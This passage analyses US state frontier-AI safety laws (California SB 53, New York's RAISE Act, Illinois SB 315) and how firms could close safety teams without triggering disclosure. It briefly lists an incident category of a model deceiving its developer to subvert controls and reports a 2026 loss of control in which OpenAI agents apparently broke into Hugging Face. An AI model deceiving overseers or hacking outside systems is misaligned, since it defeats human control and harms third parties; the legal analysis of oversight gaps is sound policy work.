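Subdivision (b)(1) requires a developer to review its framework every year, but the law doesn't require it to reconsider whether any particular model is still safe enough to sell. A company that published its first framework in January 2026 would owe its first review by January 2027, if the year is counted as 12 months from publication.

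Subdivision (b)(2) requires a developer that "makes a material modification to its frontier AI framework" to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The trigger is a change to the document, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reads the provision the same way. The firm also says that companies must update their frameworks at least yearly, but the law requires only a yearly review. A company can therefore replace its safety leadership, halve its evaluation staff and reassign the power to stop releases without triggering this duty, provided that it doesn't amend its framework.

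The law doesn't define "material modification". Its definitions use "material modifications" for further changes to a model after its original training, which doesn't help decide which edits to a governance passage count. Elsewhere in US law, "material" usually means important enough to influence a reasonable person's decision. By that standard, giving the head of product the final say on releases is material, but renaming a committee isn't. A harder case is replacing "the chief risk officer" with "a designated executive". That edit ought to count because it removes a promise that a particular post exists, even though it looks like tidying. The Act's instruction that courts construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes" supports that reading. Even so, the company makes the first decision about materiality, and no agency reviews it.

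The law doesn't specify what the justification must contain. "We have moved testing into the product teams" might be enough, and no official can reject it as inadequate. The company may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes the redaction and keeps the original for five years. It could therefore redact some organisational details, such as which staff guard the model's parameters.

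The statute also doesn't settle which text binds the company during the 30 days. Suppose the second company adopts a new framework on 1 July, closes its group on 2 July and publishes the new text on 31 July. For most of that month, the published framework contains a promise that the company has already dropped. The company would say that it complied with its framework as modified. The attorney general could reply that the duty to comply applies to the published framework, because subdivision (a) imposes the duties to comply and to publish in the same sentence.

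### Reports on models and their internal use

Under subdivision (c), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or "substantially modified" model. A large developer's report summarises its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps it took under its framework. An internal change leaves the model as it was, so no report is due. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the European Code's Measure 7.6, which can require a company to reopen the safety case for a model already on sale. Readers might notice a difference if the next model's report describes less thorough testing than the last one did.

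Reports under subdivision (d) could reveal more. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its own use of its models. Developers use their models internally to write code and run experiments, often before release, and a careful assessment of that use has to consider who monitors it. If the spring summary credited a 12-person monitoring team and the summer one didn't mention it, an official could ask what had changed.

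However, the law doesn't specify what a summary must contain. The word "any" also arguably means that a company has nothing to send if it has done no assessments, which is most likely just after it has closed the group that did them. Because the summaries cover only internal use, they wouldn't show that a company had lost the staff who review customers' misuse.

Few people will read these summaries. The law exempts them from public records requests, and the Office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The law expressly lets the Office share incident reports and whistleblower reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't list the quarterly summaries there. An official who noticed that a team was gone might not know whether she could tell the attorney general, the only person who can sue.

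### When a promise becomes enforceable

The attorney general can enforce the specific commitments in a framework. If the second company closes its group without editing its framework and the quarterly tests stop, it is failing to comply. Subdivision (e) also prohibits a large developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about whether it has carried out or followed its framework. If the company released a new model in September and still credited the group with testing in its report, that statement would be false.

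An exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". An employee who copied last year's paragraph into the report may have acted in good faith, but the company that closed the group would probably struggle to show that the statement was reasonable. Because the exception covers only statements, a company that honestly misreads its own framework and breaks it has no good-faith defence, although its honesty could reduce the penalty, which depends on severity.

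Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the law. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to the current $1 million per violation. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, one maximum penalty would be about 0.2% of annual revenue. The law doesn't explain how to count violations when a breach continues. If a company closed a group and then missed three rounds of tests on five models, that could count as one violation, three or 15.

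These rules give companies an incentive to write vague commitments, since a company can violate only the commitments it has made. A company can also limit what it commits to in the document it uses to comply with the law. Anthropic, for instance, has a separate compliance document for SB 53. New York's framework clause is nearly identical, so developers will face the same incentive there.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

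The first public dispute under the law was over the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, a risk level under the framework. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the associated cybersecurity safeguards as a precaution.

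Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework also required safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, when the model posed high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the model's safety report had clarified the intent.

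OpenAI said that its tests and experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had not found long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and was using proxy tests. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, thought the wording wasn't ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

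OpenAI broke its own framework, and therefore the law, if the framework required the extra safeguards for every model with high cyber risk, but probably didn't if autonomy was also a condition. OpenAI's reading that it was a condition is possible, but the company wrote the text and could have amended it before the release. OpenAI may also have done more than clarify the framework. If the explanation in the safety report narrowed the framework's requirements, it looks like a material modification, and the company should have published the modified framework with a justification.

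The same argument could easily arise over an internal change, because governance passages rely on words such as "independent", "dedicated" and "qualified", which are at least as open to interpretation as a rule about cyber risk. A company that moved its evaluators under the head of product could say they were still independent in the sense it had always intended.

### Why a lost safety team is not an incident

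Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
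- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in order to subvert controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Closing a team fits none of these categories, even if the team was the main safeguard. According to the committee's analysis, late amendments limited some of the categories to events that actually cause harm. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the July 2026 loss of control in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called that a mistake. A reorganisation is much further from what the law covers than that attack was.

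Losing a safety team can also delay required reports, because the 15 days run from discovery and monitoring staff are often the people who would discover that a model had been deceiving its developer. If no one reads the logs, the company will find fewer incidents to report.

### The whistleblower route

The staff of a team that has been closed can tell the attorney general themselves. SB 53 added a chapter to the Labor Code that protects a "covered employee", defined as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most members of an evaluation or misuse-monitoring group would qualify.

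The law protects such an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. The second ground is more useful for internal changes. If the framework promised quarterly tests and the tests have stopped, an evaluator can report the breach without showing that anyone is in danger. If the framework is vague, there may be no breach to report, and the evaluator would need reasonable cause to believe that closing the group had created a specific danger.

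The protections are fairly strong:

- A developer may not enforce or enter into a contract that prevents these disclosures, which matters when a departing team is signing severance agreements.
- If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway.
- A large developer must run an anonymous internal channel and share the disclosures with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except with those whom the report accuses.

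Through that channel, a board that approved a merger of safety teams on management's assurances could hear from the staff within three months. The staff can also raise a concern before the closure, while they can still do the work they are worried about.

Coverage after a closure is less certain. SB 53 defines a covered employee in the present tense, so a former evaluator who now writes product code may no longer qualify. California's general whistleblower statute still protects her if she reports a violation of the law. Late amendments removed SB 53's protection for contractors, according to the committee's analysis, so replacing evaluators with contractors would leave fewer people protected.

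NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 53 is the narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The older bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), had more provisions about people inside the company.

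| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible officer | Developer designates senior personnel to ensure compliance | Developer describes its governance practices; no post required |
| Detail of the safety document | Enough for a third party to check whether the company followed it | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects |
| Yearly sign-off | Statement to the attorney general, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior | None |
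| Audit | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None in the text signed in 2025 |
| Unredacted safety document | Attorney general can see it on request | Company keeps it for five years |

SB 1047 required companies to carry out their safety protocol as written, "including by designating senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance", but it didn't require them to name those people publicly. It set no deadline for telling anyone if one of them resigned. The duty was in a list of steps to take before starting to train a model, which leaves some doubt about whether a vacancy two years later would have been a breach. The attorney general might have noticed a new signature on the next yearly statement, but only if the person who left had signed the last one.

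The audit clause would have done more by requiring auditors to assess the company's "designation and empowerment" of its senior personnel. An auditor would have had to check whether the responsible officer could still do the job, so a company that kept the officer but removed her staff and her power to delay a release would have had trouble passing. SB 53 as signed has no comparable test.

SB 1047 also defined a safety incident more broadly, including "the critical failure of technical or administrative controls" where this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to report incidents within 72 hours. Closing the only group that reviewed alerts about biological misuse could plausibly have been a critical failure of an administrative control. A company would have argued that an ordinary management decision isn't a failure, but the clause made the opposing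 argument possible.

### Enforcement and guidance in 2026

Attorney General Rob Bonta has used powers that predate SB 53 to investigate one large developer, OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September, in an investigation of incidents involving the company's models. The state sued on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. Unfair competition law also covers business practices that violate other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case.

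The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 penalises two similar breaches, failing to follow a framework and making false statements about it. The complaint also blames the Hugging Face attack on an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. These claims are unproven, but if the theory succeeds, a company that assured the public of constant human oversight and then dismissed the overseers could be liable even if its framework was vague. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, so investigators may wait a long time for answers about internal decisions.

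There is still little guidance on how specific a framework must be. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail among California's early choices in implementing the law. The report presents SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices while government bodies verify their claims. A one-line passage on governance gives those bodies almost nothing to verify, so the bargain works for internal changes only if frameworks specify who does what.

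It isn't clear who could require that. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Newsom signed two more bills on AI safeguards in 2026. California now has audit laws that add outside checks, but the framework clauses appear to be unchanged. By 1 January 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "material modification". SB 53 gives no agency express power to define that term, which leaves it to the courts, once someone brings a case, or the Legislature.

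## New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's SB 53. It adds a filing that large developers must keep current and an office that can make rules, both of which California lacks. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment, Senate Bill 8828, became law on 27 March 2026. It repealed the December text and replaced it with a new article, so some legal commentary from that winter describes duties that no longer exist.

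### A framework "in detail"

New York's and California's laws apply to the same companies and impose most of the same duties, including those on publishing, following and updating a framework. Both cover the same four kinds of critical safety incident, but New York gives companies 72 hours to report one and California gives them 15 days.

The framework clauses differ in a few words. Under SB 53, a framework describes how the developer "approaches" each of ten subjects. In the final New York text, published by the New York State Senate, it must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, says in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that frameworks may look no different than they would have without the different wording.

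He may be right about testing, which the larger developers already describe at length. Governance passages are usually much thinner. A single sentence saying that senior leadership oversees implementation probably satisfies SB 53, but it is hard to call that a detailed description. New York's attorney general can seek penalties when a large developer fails to publish "a compliant document", so a vague passage could itself be a violation.

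If New York's attorney general takes that view, more frameworks will describe committees, reporting lines and powers to stop a release, and companies will have to revise them after more reorganisations. A company that uses one framework for both states would also give California's attorney general a more specific promise to enforce.

This argument is limited because the governance item is worded as in SB 53. A developer could describe its committees in detail without stating how many people evaluate its models, and still claim to have covered the subject.

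### The senior-personnel clause

The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, S6953-B, came closer to requiring a responsible officer. It required a "safety and security protocol" instead of a framework. The protocol had to designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance, and it had to be specific enough for a reader to readily determine whether the company had followed it. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists both as requirements of the amended law, but Senate Bill 8828 contains neither.

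The clause dropped from the final Act, like a similar one in California's vetoed SB 1047, did not require a developer to report a resignation. But it did require the protocol to designate a responsible senior person, so a developer that abolished the post without assigning its duties to another senior person would have had a protocol missing a required element. Under the final Act, a developer may choose governance practices that give the job to no particular executive.

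The amendment also removed a duty to have safeguards. Atleson points out that the December version required developers to implement safeguards against unreasonable risk of critical harm before deploying a model. That requirement might have given the attorney general an argument against a company that released a model after dismissing the people who ran its safeguards. The final Act requires developers to describe their safeguards and implement them as described.

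### Risk summaries and reports from staff

As in California, large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summary is due to the Department of Financial Services within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A developer can propose another reasonable schedule, but the Department's new office for the Act must agree to it, whereas in California the developer sets the schedule itself.

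New York's rules on sharing the summaries are also clearer. The office may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who alone can sue a developer for breaking its framework. An official who noticed that a developer's summaries no longer mentioned a monitoring team could therefore alert the attorney general.

Whistleblowers have weaker protection under the RAISE Act than under SB 53. Marian Waldmann Agarwal of Morrison Foerster told the Cybersecurity Law Report that the RAISE Act's lack of a whistleblower provision was a big difference between the two laws. New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, still protects current and former employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. A former evaluator could rely on it to report that her company had stopped the tests its framework promised.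 But the RAISE Act doesn't require an anonymous internal reporting channel like the one in SB 53.

### The disclosure statement

Section 1428 of the Act has no counterpart in California. Under it, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of administering the Act. The statement must include:

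- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- if the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more of the developer, and everyone who did so in the preceding five years (if it is publicly traded, only owners of 50% or more);
- the name and contact details of a point of contact, a secondary contact and a tertiary contact.

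The list has no entries about safety staff, the board, or the executive responsible for the framework, so a developer could close its evaluation group and replace its chief risk officer without making any entry inaccurate.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, whenever ownership of the model is transferred, or whenever there is "a material change to the information reported", whichever comes first. A company that files on 1 January 2027 and has neither a transfer nor a material change would have to renew by 1 January 2029.

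Some summaries of the Act leave out the material-change trigger. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) mention only the two-year cycle and changes of ownership. The law firm Davis Polk includes the material-change trigger, and the statute clearly contains it. A developer relying on the shorter summaries could miss the only event trigger in the Act that a resignation might set off.

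### Whether a new contact is a material change

The Act doesn't define "material change", so it's debatable whether a developer would have to renew its statement if, for example, its main point of contact left in March 2027 and a colleague took over.

Several features of the text suggest that a company must update its statement when a named contact leaves. The statement has to be "current", and one that names someone who has left is not current in the ordinary sense. The contacts exist so that officials can reach the company, which they cannot do through someone who no longer works there. The drafters also asked for the list of present owners as it stands "at the time of the filing" but put no such limit on the contacts, which suggests they expected the contact details to stay accurate.

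But the word "material" must exclude some changes. Each developer gives three contacts, so if the tertiary contact leaves, officials can still reach the company through the other two. A company might also argue that a new name behind the same telephone number and shared mailbox makes no practical difference.

Whether a change of contact is material probably depends on which contact has changed. The Act makes the "point of contact" responsible for receiving official inquiries and gives the secondary and tertiary contacts no separate task. Replacing the main contact would then be a material change, while replacing only the tertiary contact probably wouldn't be. A careful company would file in either case, since submitting a new form is much easier than disputing the question with a regulator.

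The Act also does not say how many days a company has for the renewal. Read literally, "whenever" means at once, so a company could be out of compliance the day after its contact resigned. The office could solve this by allowing a short grace period.

### Why a contact is not a responsible officer

Even on the strictest reading, this duty tracks the wrong people. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* reproduces the codified section, which gives the point of contact one job, "receiving inquiries relating to this article" from the office or other government bodies. The contact need not be senior, know how the models are tested, or have any power over a release. An outside lawyer or a member of the government-relations team could serve as the contact.

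So a company might have to file when the employee who answers official letters changes jobs, but not when its head of safety resigns. If the head of safety is also the main contact, the office will learn that the contact has changed, but not why she left, whether anyone has taken over her safety work, or whether the new contact has any part in it.

The public would learn even less, since the office only has to publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. However, a journalist could request a disclosure statement under New York's public records law, because the Act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from that law but not disclosure statements. The law's general exceptions for matters such as trade secrets and personal privacy would still apply.

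### Two sets of penalties

The Act has separate penalties for failures over the disclosure statement and for failures over safety documents and conduct.

| | Section 1428 | Section 1427 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The office, after notice and a hearing | The attorney general, in a civil action |
| Amount | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid assessments | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
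| What it covers | Failing to file a current statement, leaving false information uncorrected, not paying the company's share of costs | Failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, false statements, unreported incidents, breaking the company's own framework |

The daily penalty is small for companies of this size. A developer that left its statement out of date for a year would owe $365,000, about 0.07% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Daily penalties would take 1,000 days to add up to the maximum for a first violation under section 1427.

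An out-of-date statement might also fall under section 1427. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists the disclosure statement among the documents whose absence lets the attorney general sue. That reading is probably right, since the penalties in section 1428 are "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the Act. A company could object that section 1427 covers documents "published or transmitted", whereas a disclosure statement is "filed", but the distinction is weak.

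Companies may still face the smaller penalty more often. Vivek Mohan of Gibson Dunn told the Cybersecurity Law Report that the Department would probably vigorously enforce "black letter" filing and fee requirements, but that enforcement of less clear standards was harder to predict. A wrong contact name is easy to prove, while proving that a company's evaluators are no longer "independent" in the sense its framework intended would take a lawsuit. If Mohan is right, the state will be stricter about the accuracy of the contact list than about changes that affect safety.

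Besides facing the fine, a company with a lapsed filing breaks the law each day it continues to develop or operate a model in New York, because the Act requires a current statement for both. The Act gives the office no express power to shut down a model over a lapsed filing.

### The office's power to ask for more

The Act's weakness on internal changes could be repaired without new legislation, because the office has two ways to demand more information.

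Under section 1428, the disclosure statement must follow the form that the office prescribes and contain "all the information required by the office". Davis Polk reads this as allowing the Department to require information beyond the statutory list. The office could use the form to ask who is responsible for the framework, who can stop a release, and how many full-time staff evaluate models for catastrophic risk.

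Companies would have to update their answers to such questions after a material change, because the renewal duty covers whatever they have reported. A developer that reported 40 evaluators and then closed the group would have to file again, even if its framework had never mentioned the group. New York would then have a filing requirement triggered by internal changes.

The other route is section 1429, which authorises the office to adopt rules and provides that it "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would help safety and transparency. The section gives three examples: information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office. Staffing and governance are not among them, but the list is not exhaustive ("including but not limited to").

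An agency can consider anything, so "may consider" would achieve nothing if read literally. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* sensibly takes it to mean that the office may impose such requirements. The legislature's findings also call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures", which describes a headcount or the name of a post-holder better than a general account of safety culture.

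A developer could challenge a rule of this kind under *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), in which New York's highest court struck down a health agency's indoor smoking rules, partly because legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the subject. The developer might argue that the office can't restore the clause on senior personnel that legislators removed in 2026. The office would have a good answer, since the same amendment gave it open-ended power over reporting, and asking who holds a post is different from requiring that the post exist. That answer would be weaker if the office tried to set minimum staffing or insisted on approving senior managers, as some bank regulators do.

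Davis Polk notes that the Department's regulations must go through notice and comment, so developers could see and object to a proposal before it took effect. Developers might also argue that a new question on the form is a rule and needs the same process.

Section 1429 suits notification better than reassessment, because the additional requirements it mentions concern "reporting or publication". It would be a stretch to use that power to make a company retest a model after the company loses its evaluators. The general power to implement the Act might support something narrower, such as a definition of "material modification" that covers a change in who can stop a release.

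### Registration in autumn 2026

Hochul announced on 21 September that large developers would have to register from November. The office in the Department is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). She also appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). He was DIGIT's first full-time hire, though other Department staff were already working on the law and more recruits were due. An office this small could record that a safety team had closed, but it might struggle to investigate the closure's significance.

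DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). To register, a developer must set up access, confirm that the person filing may act for the company, and submit the required information. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* adds that the state may take action against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how.

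On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit to enforce the Act and other AI safety laws. The state has created a research centre at Binghamton University, which will work with DIGIT to review the frameworks that companies submit. The review is an early chance to settle how much a framework must say about governance to describe it "in detail". If the reviewers accept one sentence about senior leadership, other developers will have little reason to write more.

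Infobae reports that Hochul is considering further changes to the law, including "kill switches" that could isolate or shut down a model that is out of control. Such a rule would need to ensure that someone with the authority to use the switch is on duty when it is needed. From January 2028, DIGIT must publish a yearly report that can recommend amendments to the Act.

### Federal opposition

The Trump administration wants a single federal approach to AI in place of separate state laws. Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, directed action against what it called "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws, including possible lawsuits. Bradford Newman of Eversheds Sutherland told the Cybersecurity Law Report that a federal challenge to the RAISE Act was "almost guaranteed". He expected the government to argue that the Act burdens interstate commerce and that federal law pre-empts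 it.

An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so delaying the Act would take a court order or legislation from Congress. In November 2026, New York was preparing for the Act to start on time. Newman himself advised companies to be ready to comply while any challenge was under way.

If a court struck down part of the Act, that could matter more for internal changes than a delay would. Under the Act's severability clause, the rest would survive. Section 1428 looks more vulnerable to legal challenge than the framework duties because it prohibits a company from operating a model in the state until it has filed and paid. If a court removed only that section, New York would keep rules close to California's, and DIGIT would lose the disclosure form but keep its rulemaking power under section 1429.

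## Independent audits in Illinois, California and the White House accord

An outside auditor could discover that a company had closed its evaluation group even if the company had no duty to tell anyone. Illinois requires audits under a law signed on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state as the first to do so. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require them. In September 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors, though neither requires developers to hire one, and six companies promised audits in an accord with the White House.

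### What the Illinois auditor must check

The Illinois law, SB 315, copies most of SB 53, including the revenue and computing thresholds, the ten subjects of the framework and the 30-day deadline for publishing a material modification. Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an audit duty. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large frontier developer if that is later, a company must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10, which also contains the duties on frameworks, release reports, summaries of internal use and truthful statements.

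The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied and explain any material deviations. The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation. The clause closely follows the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, so an officer who had kept her title but lost her authority would count against the company here too.

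SB 1047 also required companies to designate responsible officers, but Illinois does not. A developer there only has to describe its governance practices, as in California. It could therefore have no responsible officer and receive a critical audit report without breaking the law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a company that skips its audit, and up to $3 million for a later violation, but the Act does not penalize weak internal controls as such.

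The audit clause doesn't mention the number of safety staff, their skills or their budget. An auditor can still consider staffing when assessing the controls, because a control that nobody operates isn't working. If four people now handle a queue of misuse alerts that 40 people used to clear, a detailed assessment should mention it. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to count the evaluators, and it sets no standard for how many are enough.

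Suppose that the two companies from the discussion of SB 53 both close their evaluation groups in 2029. The second company's framework promises quarterly tests by a standing group. If the company leaves that text unchanged, the auditor will find that the tests have stopped and report a material deviation.

If the second company amends its framework first, it breaks no promise, but the auditor can still check its published justification. The audit covers all of section 10, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. For example, "We have moved testing into the product teams" would be false if those teams weren't testing anything. In California, no one is assigned to check such statements.

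In its framework, the first company promises only that senior leadership oversees implementation with support from qualified staff. That gives the auditor little to check, so she would have to notice the closure while assessing internal controls. She probably would if she had audited the company the year before. But the Act lets the company hire a different auditor each year, and a new auditor would have to learn about the group from old reports. If a group kept its name but changed its work, noticing the change would depend on how closely the auditor looked.

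Even a thorough audit would not reopen the safety case for a model already on sale, because the auditor only has to check whether the company has complied with the Act, not whether the model is still safe enough. The audit is closer to the EU Code's Framework assessment, with the advantage that an outsider carries it out, whereas the Code's assurance role can go to a company's head of internal audit.

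### Access and publication

The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. It may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the results.

The access clause covers materials and doesn't mention interviews. Minutes and organisation charts would show that the company had closed its group, but the former members know which tests stopped and whether anyone took them over. They may be reluctant to talk to the auditor, because the Act's whistleblower section, like SB 53's, covers reports to officials and certain colleagues but not to an outside auditor. An evaluator who approached the auditor uninvited might have to rely for protection on the state's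 general Whistleblower Act, which remains in force.

Illinois and California's SB 53 both require large developers to run an anonymous internal whistleblower channel and report to directors every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) cites these duties as the reason Illinois has stronger whistleblower protection than California. A clearer addition is that staff in Illinois can use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

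Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers most of the Act. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may make the same redactions in the version they see, on grounds like those in SB 53.

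A company could try to redact its staffing figures, but it would have to describe what it had removed, so readers would know to ask about them.

### Changes between audits

No internal change requires the company to notify the auditor or bring them back. Between audits, Illinois relies on the same document trigger as California.

From 1 January 2027, Illinois also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement like New York's. The contents are the same, but developers must renew it every year instead of every two.

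Illinois officials, like New York's, could add questions to the form. If they asked each company to name the senior personnel whom the auditor assesses, replacing one of those people would probably count as a material change, and the company would have to file again. The state would then learn of the replacement without waiting for the next audit.

### How long a change could go unnoticed

If an auditor visits a company on the same date every year and finds every change since her last visit, she will discover the closure of its evaluation group at most 12 months after it happens. If the closure is equally likely to fall on any date, the average delay is six months.

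The auditor then writes a report, for which the Act sets no deadline, and the company has 30 days to publish it. If the writing takes two months, the public learns of the closure about nine months after it happened on average, and 15 months at worst.

A developer that released a major model every three months would release two models during the average wait for the auditor and four during the longest. By the time the report was public, it would have released three models in the average case and five in the longest. The auditor would examine the group's absence only after the company had released several models without the group.

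These figures are probably optimistic, for three reasons:

- Companies choose when to reorganise. One that closed its group just after the auditor left would get close to the full 12 months.
- The Act requires an audit "annually" but doesn't set a fixed date. If that means once in each calendar year, a company could hold one audit in January 2028 and the next in December 2029, with 23 months between them. The average wait would then be eleven and a half months.
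- An auditor can miss a change that the company has since reversed, such as a chief risk officer's post that stood empty from February to September.

Audits every six months would halve the average wait to three months, at roughly twice the cost. Requiring companies to notify the state within 30 days would cut the longest delay to 30 days if companies complied, and would need no extra audits. Auditors could then use the annual audit to check whether companies had complied.

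The first audits are also some way off. The invented company closed its group on 1 July 2026, and the Illinois audit and framework duties both begin 18 months later. The auditor would therefore check the company against a framework written after the group had closed.

### California's rules for auditors

California's two laws regulate the people who check AI developers. SB 813 and AB 1405 both became law on 9 September 2026, and the state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes. The texts reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) treat auditors' own internal changes as follows:

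| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A state designation for expert auditors, called independent verification organizations | A public registry of AI auditors |
| Timetable | Agency publishes application rules and criteria by 1 January 2028 | From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out covered audits |
| What auditors report about themselves | Each year, changes to their application information, and to governance policies or funding that bear on their independence | Within 90 days, changes that materially affect the information on the registry |
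| What developers report about internal changes | Nothing | Nothing |

Under SB 813, the state designates the organisations that check developers. A developer that passes a check receives no verified status or certificate from the state that it could later lose. The law also expressly does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations.

An audit could still help a company in court. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive. The law sets no expiry date for audits, so a company could cite one from March even if it closed its evaluation group in July. The injured person would have to find out about the closure and argue that the audit no longer described the company.

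AB 1405 applies to audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, which could include the controls behind an SB 53 framework. The auditor must report whether the company has followed its own safety protocols, suggest governance measures to fix any deficiencies, and disclose gaps in the evidence. The report could reveal that the company has closed a group, but it goes to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

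The 90-day rule gives auditors a firmer deadline for reporting internal changes than SB 53 gives developers. But an auditor with a vague registry entry, like a developer with a vague framework, would have fewer changes to report. The registry will show an auditor's name, contact details, certifications, working procedures and a description of up to 500 words. A firm that lost its only biosecurity specialist would have to update its entry only if the entry had relied on that specialist.

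SB 813 may reveal more of these losses, because applicants must describe their qualifications and report any later change to that information. But the first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation, so the agency might not learn for a year that a specialist left in the first week.

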